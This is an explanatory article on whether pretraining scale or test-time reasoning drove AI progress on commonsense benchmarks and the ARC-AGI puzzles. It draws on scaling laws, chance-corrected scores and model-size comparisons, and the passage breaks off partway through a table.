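# Pretraining scale and test-time reasoning as causes of AI progress on tests that are easy for humans

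## Two ways of spending computation, and the tests they are judged on

A human-easy test is one on which ordinary people score high without training and AI systems scored far lower when it first appeared. Researchers have written such tests since about 2010, usually to check whether success on narrower tasks reflected any general ability. The two families that have drawn the most attention are the commonsense suites and the ARC-AGI tests. The commonsense suites are multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge, chiefly the Winograd Schema Challenge, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA. The ARC-AGI tests are abstraction puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) use grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) uses interactive games without instructions.

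AI systems have beaten both the Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI-1, apparently in different ways. Language models trained on very large amounts of text beat the schemas in 2019. No system did well on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview did so after generating long stretches of reasoning about each puzzle. *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published in mid-2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, made the strong claim that the o3-preview result marked the end of progress toward general AI through pretraining alone. That claim depends on distinguishing the computation used to train a model from the computation used to answer a question.

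### One sentence and one grid

The best-known item in the Winograd Schema Challenge asks what "it" refers to in this sentence: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" changes it to the suitcase. Grammar does not settle either case. A reader works out the answer by knowing that an object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too big or the container is too small, so "too large" explains the failure only if it describes the trophy.

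*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern) defines a schema as two sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous reference that resolves differently in each. The tester picks one of the two at random. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any rule of thumb that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", is therefore right half the time, while people should score close to 100%. The rules also exclude sentences that word association alone would solve. For example, they exclude a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text.

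The schemas therefore seem to require a lot of stored knowledge about the world, such as how sacks stack, how a pillar can block a view, and why someone might feel ungratefully treated. The other commonsense test suites are similar. WinoGrande is a much larger collection of Winograd-like sentences, HellaSwag offers four continuations of a short description, and PIQA offers two ways of doing a practical task.

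An ARC puzzle looks very different. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very small example. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and a stroke separates the two rows of the grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

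Every input has one coloured cell, and every output is a full grid of that colour, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. The test input is still a new case, because no demonstration contains an 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right. Someone who chose the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column" would match all three demonstrations but fail the test.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that real puzzles are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible values in each, and that the solver gets two attempts. Only a perfect output counts. The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world beyond what the designers call Core Knowledge, which covers notions such as objects, simple topology and small-number arithmetic that children typically acquire before the age of four. Each puzzle follows its own logic, so the solver seems to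 need to infer a new rule each time from about three examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes the aim as measuring how efficiently a system picks up a skill, rather than how well it performs any one task.

In both cases, a machine may not need the abilities that a person uses to solve an item. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that solving Winograd schemas had turned out to be a poor measure of common sense.

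### What pretraining buys

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text without being trained for a particular use. Pretraining scale means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used in this phase.

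Developers can then adapt the model in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples, usually 10 to 100, into the text that the model reads, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. These distinctions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper also warns that fine-tuning can teach a model accidental features of a dataset, so that its scores overstate its grasp of the task.

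GPT-3 gave single-pass answers, with no intermediate steps written out. On a Winograd sentence, a tester can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which version the model assigns a higher probability. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models alongside the 175-billion-parameter one, the smallest with 125 million parameters. A set of models trained with one recipe at several sizes is a size series, the standard way to isolate the effect of scale.

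Pretraining has a fairly reliable law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their results with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is the average of -ln(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next token can't always be predicted from the text before it. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, where A sets the size of this term and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the corresponding loss added by finite training data.

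Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, found that the original constants fitted the data badly and proposed better ones: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its popular name, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the computation allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The loss then drops to about 1.921, and the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. This drop is a third of the loss that even unlimited training could remove.

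The law has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best use of a fixed budget stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter regardless. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recovered the law from models as small as 4 million parameters, though only after trying hundreds of training settings at each size.

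None of this determines the score on a given test. The loss averages over every token of every kind of text, and few of those tokens bear on questions such as whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. For example, Chinchilla used the same training computation as an older model, Gopher, and predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a broad collection of text. Its zero-shot score was 4.8 points higher than Gopher's on WinoGrande and 1.6 points higher on HellaSwag, but both models scored 81.8% on PIQA.

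Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for the pattern across 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores rose smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores fell, went up and down, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up and an irregular one in another's. These results can be partly reconciled with the pattern by a finding that *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, as long as they trained on the same data. So loss may well determine the score within one family of models, but one still has to measure the score at each loss.

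### What happens before the answer

Test-time reasoning is computation a model spends on a question before answering it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms that do not change the model's weights.

A model can write one long chain of thought, where each step becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next. On the grid puzzle, the model might propose the left-column rule, apply it to the test input, get an empty grid and try another rule. If the model starts badly, it has to recover within the same chain.

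A system can instead sample many complete answers independently and choose one by majority vote or with a checker. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. A checker that is slightly too lenient becomes a bigger problem with more samples, because it has more chances to accept a wrong answer.

The system can also search over partial solutions, scoring unfinished attempts, extending the promising ones and dropping the others. This saves computation on attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but the system may drop a good one early.

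Test-time training changes the model's weights. Before answering an ARC puzzle, the system fine-tunes its model on that puzzle's demonstrations and artificial variants of them. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. They also describe an extreme version, CompressARC, which has no pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains a network of 76,000 parameters from random values for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

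ARC demonstrations come with known outputs, so a system can reject any candidate rule that fails to reproduce them. This check is imperfect, as the left-column rule shows, but a Winograd sentence offers nothing comparable. Sampling and search should therefore help more on ARC, for a reason that has little to do with abstraction.

Commercial systems combine several of these techniques, which can be expensive. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 results, o3-preview cost about $200 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Grok 3, which answered without extended reasoning, cost less than one cent. Part of the work can also happen outside the model, in the harness, which is the software that presents the task, stores the model's notes and passes on its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness.

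The effects of computation used in pretraining and at test time are hard to compare because models mostly learn to reason through further training. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. Training rewards the chains that lead to good answers, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Many such models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they generate before they answer. Lowering it reduces the computation used on a question but doesn't undo the earlier training. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of test-time computation either because, as Hariri and colleagues point out, two released models may differ at once in training signal, reasoning style, computation per question and how the system picks its final answer. Reasoning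 also still depends on pretraining. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning works reliably only on subjects that the pretraining data cover well enough.

### Reading the scores

Closure is the point at which the best AI system reaches the measured human score on a test's held-out (unpublished) questions. For ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

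Comparing progress across tests also requires a correction for chance. Suppose a system knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

The correction lowers Chinchilla's score on WinoGrande, where g is 50%, from 74.9% to 49.8%. Its PIQA score of 81.8% is slightly higher than its HellaSwag score of 80.8%, but PIQA has two options per question and HellaSwag has four, so after correction HellaSwag is higher, at 74.4% to 63.6%. The correction barely changes ARC scores, because even a 2 by 2 grid of known size has 10,000 possible outputs. Grok 3's 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1 stays 5.5%. A model at 50% on WinoGrande and a model at 0% on ARC both score 0% after correction, and a rise of ten points on WinoGrande becomes a rise of twenty. Closure does not change,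 because the same formula applies to the human score.

The correction does not remove another difference, which is that ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid. If a model got each cell of a 10 by 10 output right independently with 95% accuracy, it would complete 0.6% of grids. At 99% accuracy it would complete 37%, and at 99.9% it would complete 90%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a flat line followed by a sudden rise in scores can come partly from the scoring, even when accuracy per cell improves steadily.

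### What would count as evidence

Crediting either pretraining scale or test-time reasoning with raising a test score to the human level is a claim about what would have happened without it. Evaluating that claim requires asking whether models that answer in a single pass would have reached that level if developers had kept enlarging them, and whether much smaller models would have reached it with reasoning added.

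Comparing models of different sizes can partly show whether pretraining scale or test-time reasoning closed the gap to human performance on a test. Comparing release dates can't, because reasoning models also came later and had newer data. If single-pass scores, corrected for chance, climb to the human level as models grow, then pretraining scale was sufficient for that test. If they stay near zero across a thousandfold range of sizes, and one of those models reaches the human level once it reasons, then scale was insufficient over that range and reasoning closed the gap. People tend to leave out the results for small models that reason. If these fail where large models with the same reasoning budget succeed, then the test required both scale and reasoning, and closing the gap can't be credited to either one alone.

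## When each test fell, and to what kind of system

The Winograd schemas went unsolved for about nine years, and then language models raised the best score from near chance to 90% in under eighteen months. The newer commonsense suites lasted about two years. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in the same year as HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, but OpenAI's GPT models were still scoring 5% or less on it in 2024.

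| Test | Published | Human score | Early AI score | Level with people, or nearly | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2010–11 | 92.1% or 96.5% | about 50% (chance) | 2019, at 90.1% | Pretrained model, fine-tuned on similar questions |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 2021, at 91.3% | Larger pretrained model, fine-tuned |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | 2021, at 93.9% | Larger pretrained model, fine-tuned |
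| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 0% (in 2020) | by June 2026, at 98.5% | Reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 60% (average tester) | under 30% (forecast) | by February 2026, at 84.6% | Reasoning model |

The three commonsense scores in the fifth column are each a few points below the human score, so none is closure in the strict sense. The two ARC rows use different human baselines. If the baseline for ARC-AGI-2 were a panel of people who between them solve every puzzle, AI systems would still be about four points short.

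### The Winograd schemas

The Winograd schema competition ran only once, in 2016. According to Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 history, six systems entered, and the best answered 58% of the 60 pronoun questions correctly. Most of the others relied on knowledge their builders had added to cover the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

The same history describes a later program by Sharma. Its reasoning algorithm solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when a parser prepared the sentences. So a short logical argument was enough for most schemas once someone had interpreted the sentences and found the relevant facts. Pretraining on text plausibly helps with both of these steps.

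The first big gain from language models came in 2018. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) applied the substitution method described earlier to the schemas. They got better results by scoring only the words after the substitution, which raised one model from 53.8% to 56.4%. In the trophy sentence, this means comparing the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". Scoring the whole sentence also counts how likely the noun itself was, before the model has seen the words that decide the answer.

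The choice of training text made a larger difference. Trinh and Le picked out the nearly one million web documents that shared the most word sequences with the test questions, leaving the answers out of the comparison. One model trained on these documents scored 62.6%, while ten models trained on other text scored 61.5% by voting together. The final ensemble of 14 models reached 63.7%, against a previous best of 52.8%.

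GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge in early 2019 without fine-tuning. Soon afterwards, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) partly separated the effect of model size from that of fine-tuning in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, on about 1,300 easier questions of the same type.

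| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (smaller) | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BERT-large | 61.9% | 71.4% |

The larger size alone added 5.5 points, fine-tuning alone added 5.9, and both together added 15. That is 3.6 points more than the sum of the separate effects, so fine-tuning may have helped the larger model more, but 3.6 points is only ten of the 273 sentences. The kind of fine-tuning data mattered more than the amount. BERT-large scored 61.9% both before and after training on 2.4 million sentences generated automatically from Wikipedia. Further training on the 1,300 human-written questions raised its score to 72.5%.

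RoBERTa, which is BERT pretrained for longer on more data, then made the largest jump. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it on nearly the same human-written questions and got 83.1%, about 12 points above BERT-large. Most of that difference must come from pretraining. RoBERTa scored 90.1% when they fine-tuned it on their own, much larger collection instead.

Kocijan and colleagues count this result as the defeat of the challenge. The score was still below the two usual human scores, 92.1% from a 2015 study and 96.5% from Sakaguchi and colleagues' own crowd workers. A third human score, 86.5%, was measured by an unknown method, and Kocijan and colleagues call it anomalous. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, so by then a large enough model could do nearly as well without the tens of thousands of practice questions.

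### WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were scoring well on Winograd schemas by exploiting accidental patterns. They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new schemas, then removed those that a simple classifier could answer from RoBERTa's internal representation of the sentence. People scored 94.0% on the remaining schemas, and RoBERTa scored 79.1%.

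That 79.1% depended heavily on fine-tuning. The model was the same in every row below, and only the number of practice questions changed.

| Practice questions | RoBERTa's score on WinoGrande |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |

Sakaguchi and colleagues extended this curve and estimated that the models of the day would need more than 118,000 practice questions to match people. Researchers instead made up most of the gap with larger models. Kocijan and colleagues record that a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 84.6% in 2020, a T5 model also trained on other question-answering tasks reached 89.4%, and UNICORN reached 91.3% in 2021.

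UNICORN is the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, fine-tuned on six commonsense tests. It scored 91.3% on WinoGrande with the full training set, 93.9% on HellaSwag and 90.1% on PIQA. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) also reports 86.6% on WinoGrande, which is an average over training sets of different sizes.

HellaSwag had looked much further from being solved. Its predecessor, SWAG, fell within months when BERT scored over 86%, against 88% for people. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) responded in *HellaSwag* by having a language model write the wrong endings and keeping those that BERT-large failed to detect. Even after being fine-tuned for the finished test, BERT-large scored 47.3%. The score was low partly by design, since the researchers chose the questions to defeat the best model they had.

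Zellers and colleagues also plotted the scores of existing models against the computation used to pretrain them. They extrapolated that reaching the human score would take a billion hours on a fast graphics processor, or over 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Less than two years later, UNICORN came within 1.7 points of the human score. They were right that more pretraining would help, but the trend across a few early models was a poor guide to how soon a model would approach the human score.

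*PIQA* (2019) anticipates something like UNICORN. It predicts that researchers might match people on the test by fine-tuning heavily on a large source of similar data, but objects that this would miss the goal of learning about the physical world by interacting with it.

Three sets of results help show how much of the rise came from fine-tuning and how much from size. Chinchilla was given no practice questions, while both T5 models were fine-tuned on each test's full training set.

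| Model | Parameters | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no fine-tuning | 70 billion | 74.9% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.77 billion | 77.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| UNICORN (T5-11B), fine-tuned | 11 billion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 90.1% |

Fine-tuning brought T5-Large level with a model about 90 times its size. With fine-tuning in both cases, a 14-fold increase in size then added 10 to 14 points. UNICORN was also trained on the other commonsense tests, but this accounts for little of the gain, since the same extra training improved T5-Large by two points at most. The comparison between T5 and Chinchilla is rough because they differ in design and training text, and T5's pretraining already included some labelled language tasks. Still, size and fine-tuning could evidently substitute for each other up to about 80%, and getting above 90% by 2021 took both.

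General-purpose models have since come close without fine-tuning on the test. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 with only a few examples in its prompt, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). UNICORN had scored nearly four points higher two years earlier, after fine-tuning on the full training set.

### ARC-AGI-1 before and after o3-preview

The early approach that worked best on ARC was brute-force program enumeration, a pure form of test-time search that uses no language model. A programmer writes a set of basic grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The system tries many short combinations of them, keeps any that turn every demonstration input into its output, and applies those to the test input.

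ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that enumeration could score up to 50% years earlier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) instead states that performance stayed below 20% until 2024. Both can be right if the 50% figure counts every puzzle that at least one of several programs solved. Pretrained models did worse by either account. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 near 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

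The next advance came from small models that kept learning during the test. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, which limited each entry's computation, the team MindsAI scored 55.5%, and the best open-source entry scored 53.5% using test-time training.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced its results for o3-preview. At OpenAI's direction, it had tested the system in two configurations on 100 unpublished puzzles and the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

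| | Lower computation | Higher computation |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for the 100 unpublished puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per unpublished puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score, unpublished puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

(The $26 is lower than the $200 that ARC Prize gave in mid-2025 because it has since switched to the prices of a cheaper OpenAI model. OpenAI had not published a price for o3-preview itself.)

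Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both configurations, so the larger run used its extra computation to make about 170 times as many attempts, not to reason longer on each one. This cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half on both sets, from 24.3% to 12.5% and from 17.2% to 8.5%. On the first set, the system already scored about 70 points above GPT-4o's 5% with six samples per puzzle, and the 172-fold increase in computation added another 12 points.

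Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average crowd worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. The cheaper configuration of o3-preview beat that average on the same puzzles, but neither configuration matched the two people who had tried the private puzzles.

The o3-preview result was less isolated than it seemed at the time. In its announcement, ARC Prize also said that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. That is higher than o3-preview's score in its cheaper run, although the puzzles were different and an ensemble put together afterwards has an advantage over any single entry. OpenAI never sold the system that ARC Prize tested, and it confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

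### From ARC-AGI-2 to November 2026

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which require several dependent steps. ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation. The winner of the 2025 competition, which again limited computation, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models scored higher and improved quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize (2025), Vahdati and colleagues, and ARC Prize's current results page.

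| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% ($2.20 per puzzle) |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
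| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have probably reached their ceiling. Ten entries on the results page, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, score exactly 98.5%, and no entry scores higher. They may all be failing the same item, perhaps because it is ambiguous.

On ARC-AGI-2, systems passed the average human tester's score of 60% within a year of the test's publication. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, and concluded that all of them shared a fundamental limitation in combining rules. The drop has since shrunk to under three points for the best systems, but it remains large for weaker ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop therefore seems to reflect the difficulty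 of the second test more than a limitation shared by all current methods.

### Order, timing and cause

RoBERTa and UNICORN answered in a single pass and came within a few points of people years before anyone had built a reasoning model. Long chains of thought were therefore not necessary for near-human scores on WinoGrande, HellaSwag or the Winograd schemas.

For ARC-AGI-1 the dates support a weaker conclusion, that scale on the order of GPT-4's was not necessary to reach about 50%. Enumeration and test-time training reached that score without a very large pretrained model. ARC Prize went further in its announcement, arguing that no amount of extra computation for GPT-4 would have produced o3-preview's scores, and that training bigger versions of the same design was not enough. The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o fit this argument but are weaker evidence. They come from three models made by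 one company, which has not published the sizes of the later two, and scores that rose only to 5% can't show what a much larger model would have done.

Systems also had more practice material for WinoGrande than for ARC. WinoGrande comes with 40,938 practice questions of the same kind as the test, while ARC comes with 400 public training puzzles, each with its own rule. With only 160 practice questions, RoBERTa scored 50.4% on WinoGrande, or 0.8% after correction for chance, which is no better than GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the difference between the tests may therefore reflect whether the models had adapted to the task. Test-time training supports this explanation, because it amounts to fine-tuning on one puzzle at a time and it worked on ARC. But adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande with no fine-tuning, and no GPT model up to GPT-4o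 managed anything similar on ARC.

The cause of the gains after December 2024 is less clear. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the rise on ARC-AGI-1 to a shift from massive pretraining to test-time computation. That may well explain the first jump, but between o3-preview's expensive run and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, the score rose three points while the cost per puzzle fell about 390-fold. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. The later system did better with less test-time computation, so the model itself must have improved. The improvement could have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, or training on more puzzles of this kind, and developers changed all of these between releases.

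The Qwen model shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. Its name gives its size as 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth of GPT-3's, yet it matched o3-preview's best score on a test where GPT-3 got nothing right. A larger parameter count therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But Qwen and GPT-3 are six years apart, and they differ in training data, training after pretraining, and how much text they generate before answering.

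## Same recipe, different sizes

The eight models in the GPT-3 series show the effect of size much better than a comparison of Qwen and GPT-3, which differ in too many other ways. Brown and colleagues gave all eight the same basic design and trained each one on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, changing only a few settings, such as the learning rate, to suit the size. The largest model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and, because the amount of text was fixed, took about 1,400 times as much computation to train.

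### GPT-3 at eight sizes

For the few-shot scores, the prompt contained 20 solved examples for HellaSwag and 50 for WinoGrande and PIQA.

| Parameters | HellaSwag, zero-shot | HellaSwag, few-shot | WinoGrande, zero-shot | WinoGrande, few-shot | PIQA, zero-shot | PIQA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.7% | 33.5% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| 350 million | 43.6% | 43.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
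| 760 million | 51.0% | 51.3% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 54.7% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 62.8% | 62.9% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 67.4% | 67.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 71.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| 175 billion | 78.9% | 79.3% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 82.3% |

Scores in every column rise with each step up in model size. Corrected for chance, the few-shot scores rise by 61 points on HellaSwag, 53 on WinoGrande and 36 on PIQA. The models had no fine-tuning and didn't write out any reasoning, so these gains come from pretraining scale alone.

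The examples in the prompt made little difference on HellaSwag and PIQA. On WinoGrande they barely helped the five smallest models but added 7.5 points to the largest model's score. Larger models therefore seem to learn more from examples in the prompt, and examples are all the solver of an ARC puzzle has to learn from.

The gains slow at the largest sizes. On zero-shot WinoGrande, the corrected score rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size up to 13 billion parameters, and by only 4 after that. The loss formula given earlier suggests why. For the smallest model, finite size adds 0.74 to the loss and finite data adds 0.13. For the largest, the size term falls to 0.06, but the data term is still 0.13 because the amount of text didn't change. These numbers are rough because the formula comes from other models trained on other text, but they suggest that Brown and colleagues had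 already got most of the improvement possible from increasing size with 300 billion tokens.

How much scale helps also depends on the recipe. *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) tested an open-source series built to resemble GPT-3. Between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, its WinoGrande score rose by 5.5 points, to 55.5%. Over the same range, GPT-3's zero-shot score rose by 10.3 points, to 62.3%.

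### Extending the WinoGrande line

How large would a model like GPT-3 have to be to match people on WinoGrande? The human score is 94.0%, or 88.0% after correction for chance. Correcting GPT-3's scores in the same way and fitting straight lines to them by least squares gives

few-shot: k = 17.2 + 18.1 × log₁₀(N)

zero-shot: k = 15.9 + 13.2 × log₁₀(N)

where k is the corrected score in percent and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 18 corrected points with examples and 13 without. Setting k to 88.0 gives about 8 trillion parameters on the few-shot line, or 47 times GPT-3's size. On the zero-shot line it gives about 290 trillion, or more than 1,600 times. The two estimates are 35-fold apart, although they describe the same eight models and the same questions.

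Later models did not follow either line closely:

- Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA, should have scored 75.9% on the zero-shot line. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), it beat GPT-3 by 2.81 points, which puts it at 73.0%. Its few-shot lead over GPT-3 was smaller, so it was also below the few-shot line.
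- Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, should have scored 70.1% zero-shot. It scored 74.9%, probably in large part because it trained on nearly five times as much text as GPT-3.
- GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt. The few-shot line reaches that score at about 1.6 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

Parameter count is a poor basis for forecasting because developers soon began to scale up data as well. But the forecast was right about the direction. General-purpose models went from barely above chance to 75% after correction, without any fine-tuning on the test, compared with 88% for people.

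### ARC puzzles by model size

Brown and colleagues did not test their series on ARC-AGI-1. The closest equivalent is in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), which tested four sizes of LLaMA, a series of Meta models with similar training. It used all 800 public puzzles, 400 easier and 400 harder. For the scores in the third column, the model had three attempts at each puzzle, using rotated and transposed versions. The last column counts answers with the right height and width, whatever their contents.

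| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within three attempts | Grid of the right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 7 (0.9%) | 14 (1.8%) | 201 (25%) |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 8 (1.0%) | 18 (2.3%) | 334 (42%) |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 14 (1.8%) | 33 (4.1%) | 429 (54%) |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 23 (2.9%) | 50 (6.3%) | 408 (51%) |
| GPT-4, size unpublished | 74 (9.3%) | 117 (14.6%) | 567 (71%) |

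Size clearly helps here too. A tenfold increase in parameters more than tripled the number of solved puzzles, but the gain was only two percentage points on the first attempt and about four and a half with three attempts. Larger models also tended to solve the puzzles that smaller ones solved, plus some others. On the 400 harder puzzles, the four LLaMA models solved 0, 1, 3 and 5 on the first attempt.

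*Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (2023) found a similar trend with BLOOM, an open series of language models. Accuracy on the public training puzzles rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

ARC distinguishes poorly between small models, because they solve so few of its puzzles. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced an easier test of the same kind of skill. The model sees a few short sequences, each with a transformed version, and has to apply the same transformation to a new sequence. For example, "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", so "4 8 5" should become "8 4". The sequences range from 1 to 32 tokens, and the transformations combine up to 31 simple operations, such as reversing, swapping and repeating.

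The next table combines their results for OpenAI models with ARC scores for the two smaller GPT-3 models, taken from *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*. The two studies used different prompts, and the smaller models may not have been exactly the same versions.

| OpenAI model | Parameters | Sequence test | ARC puzzles solved, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 39% | – |
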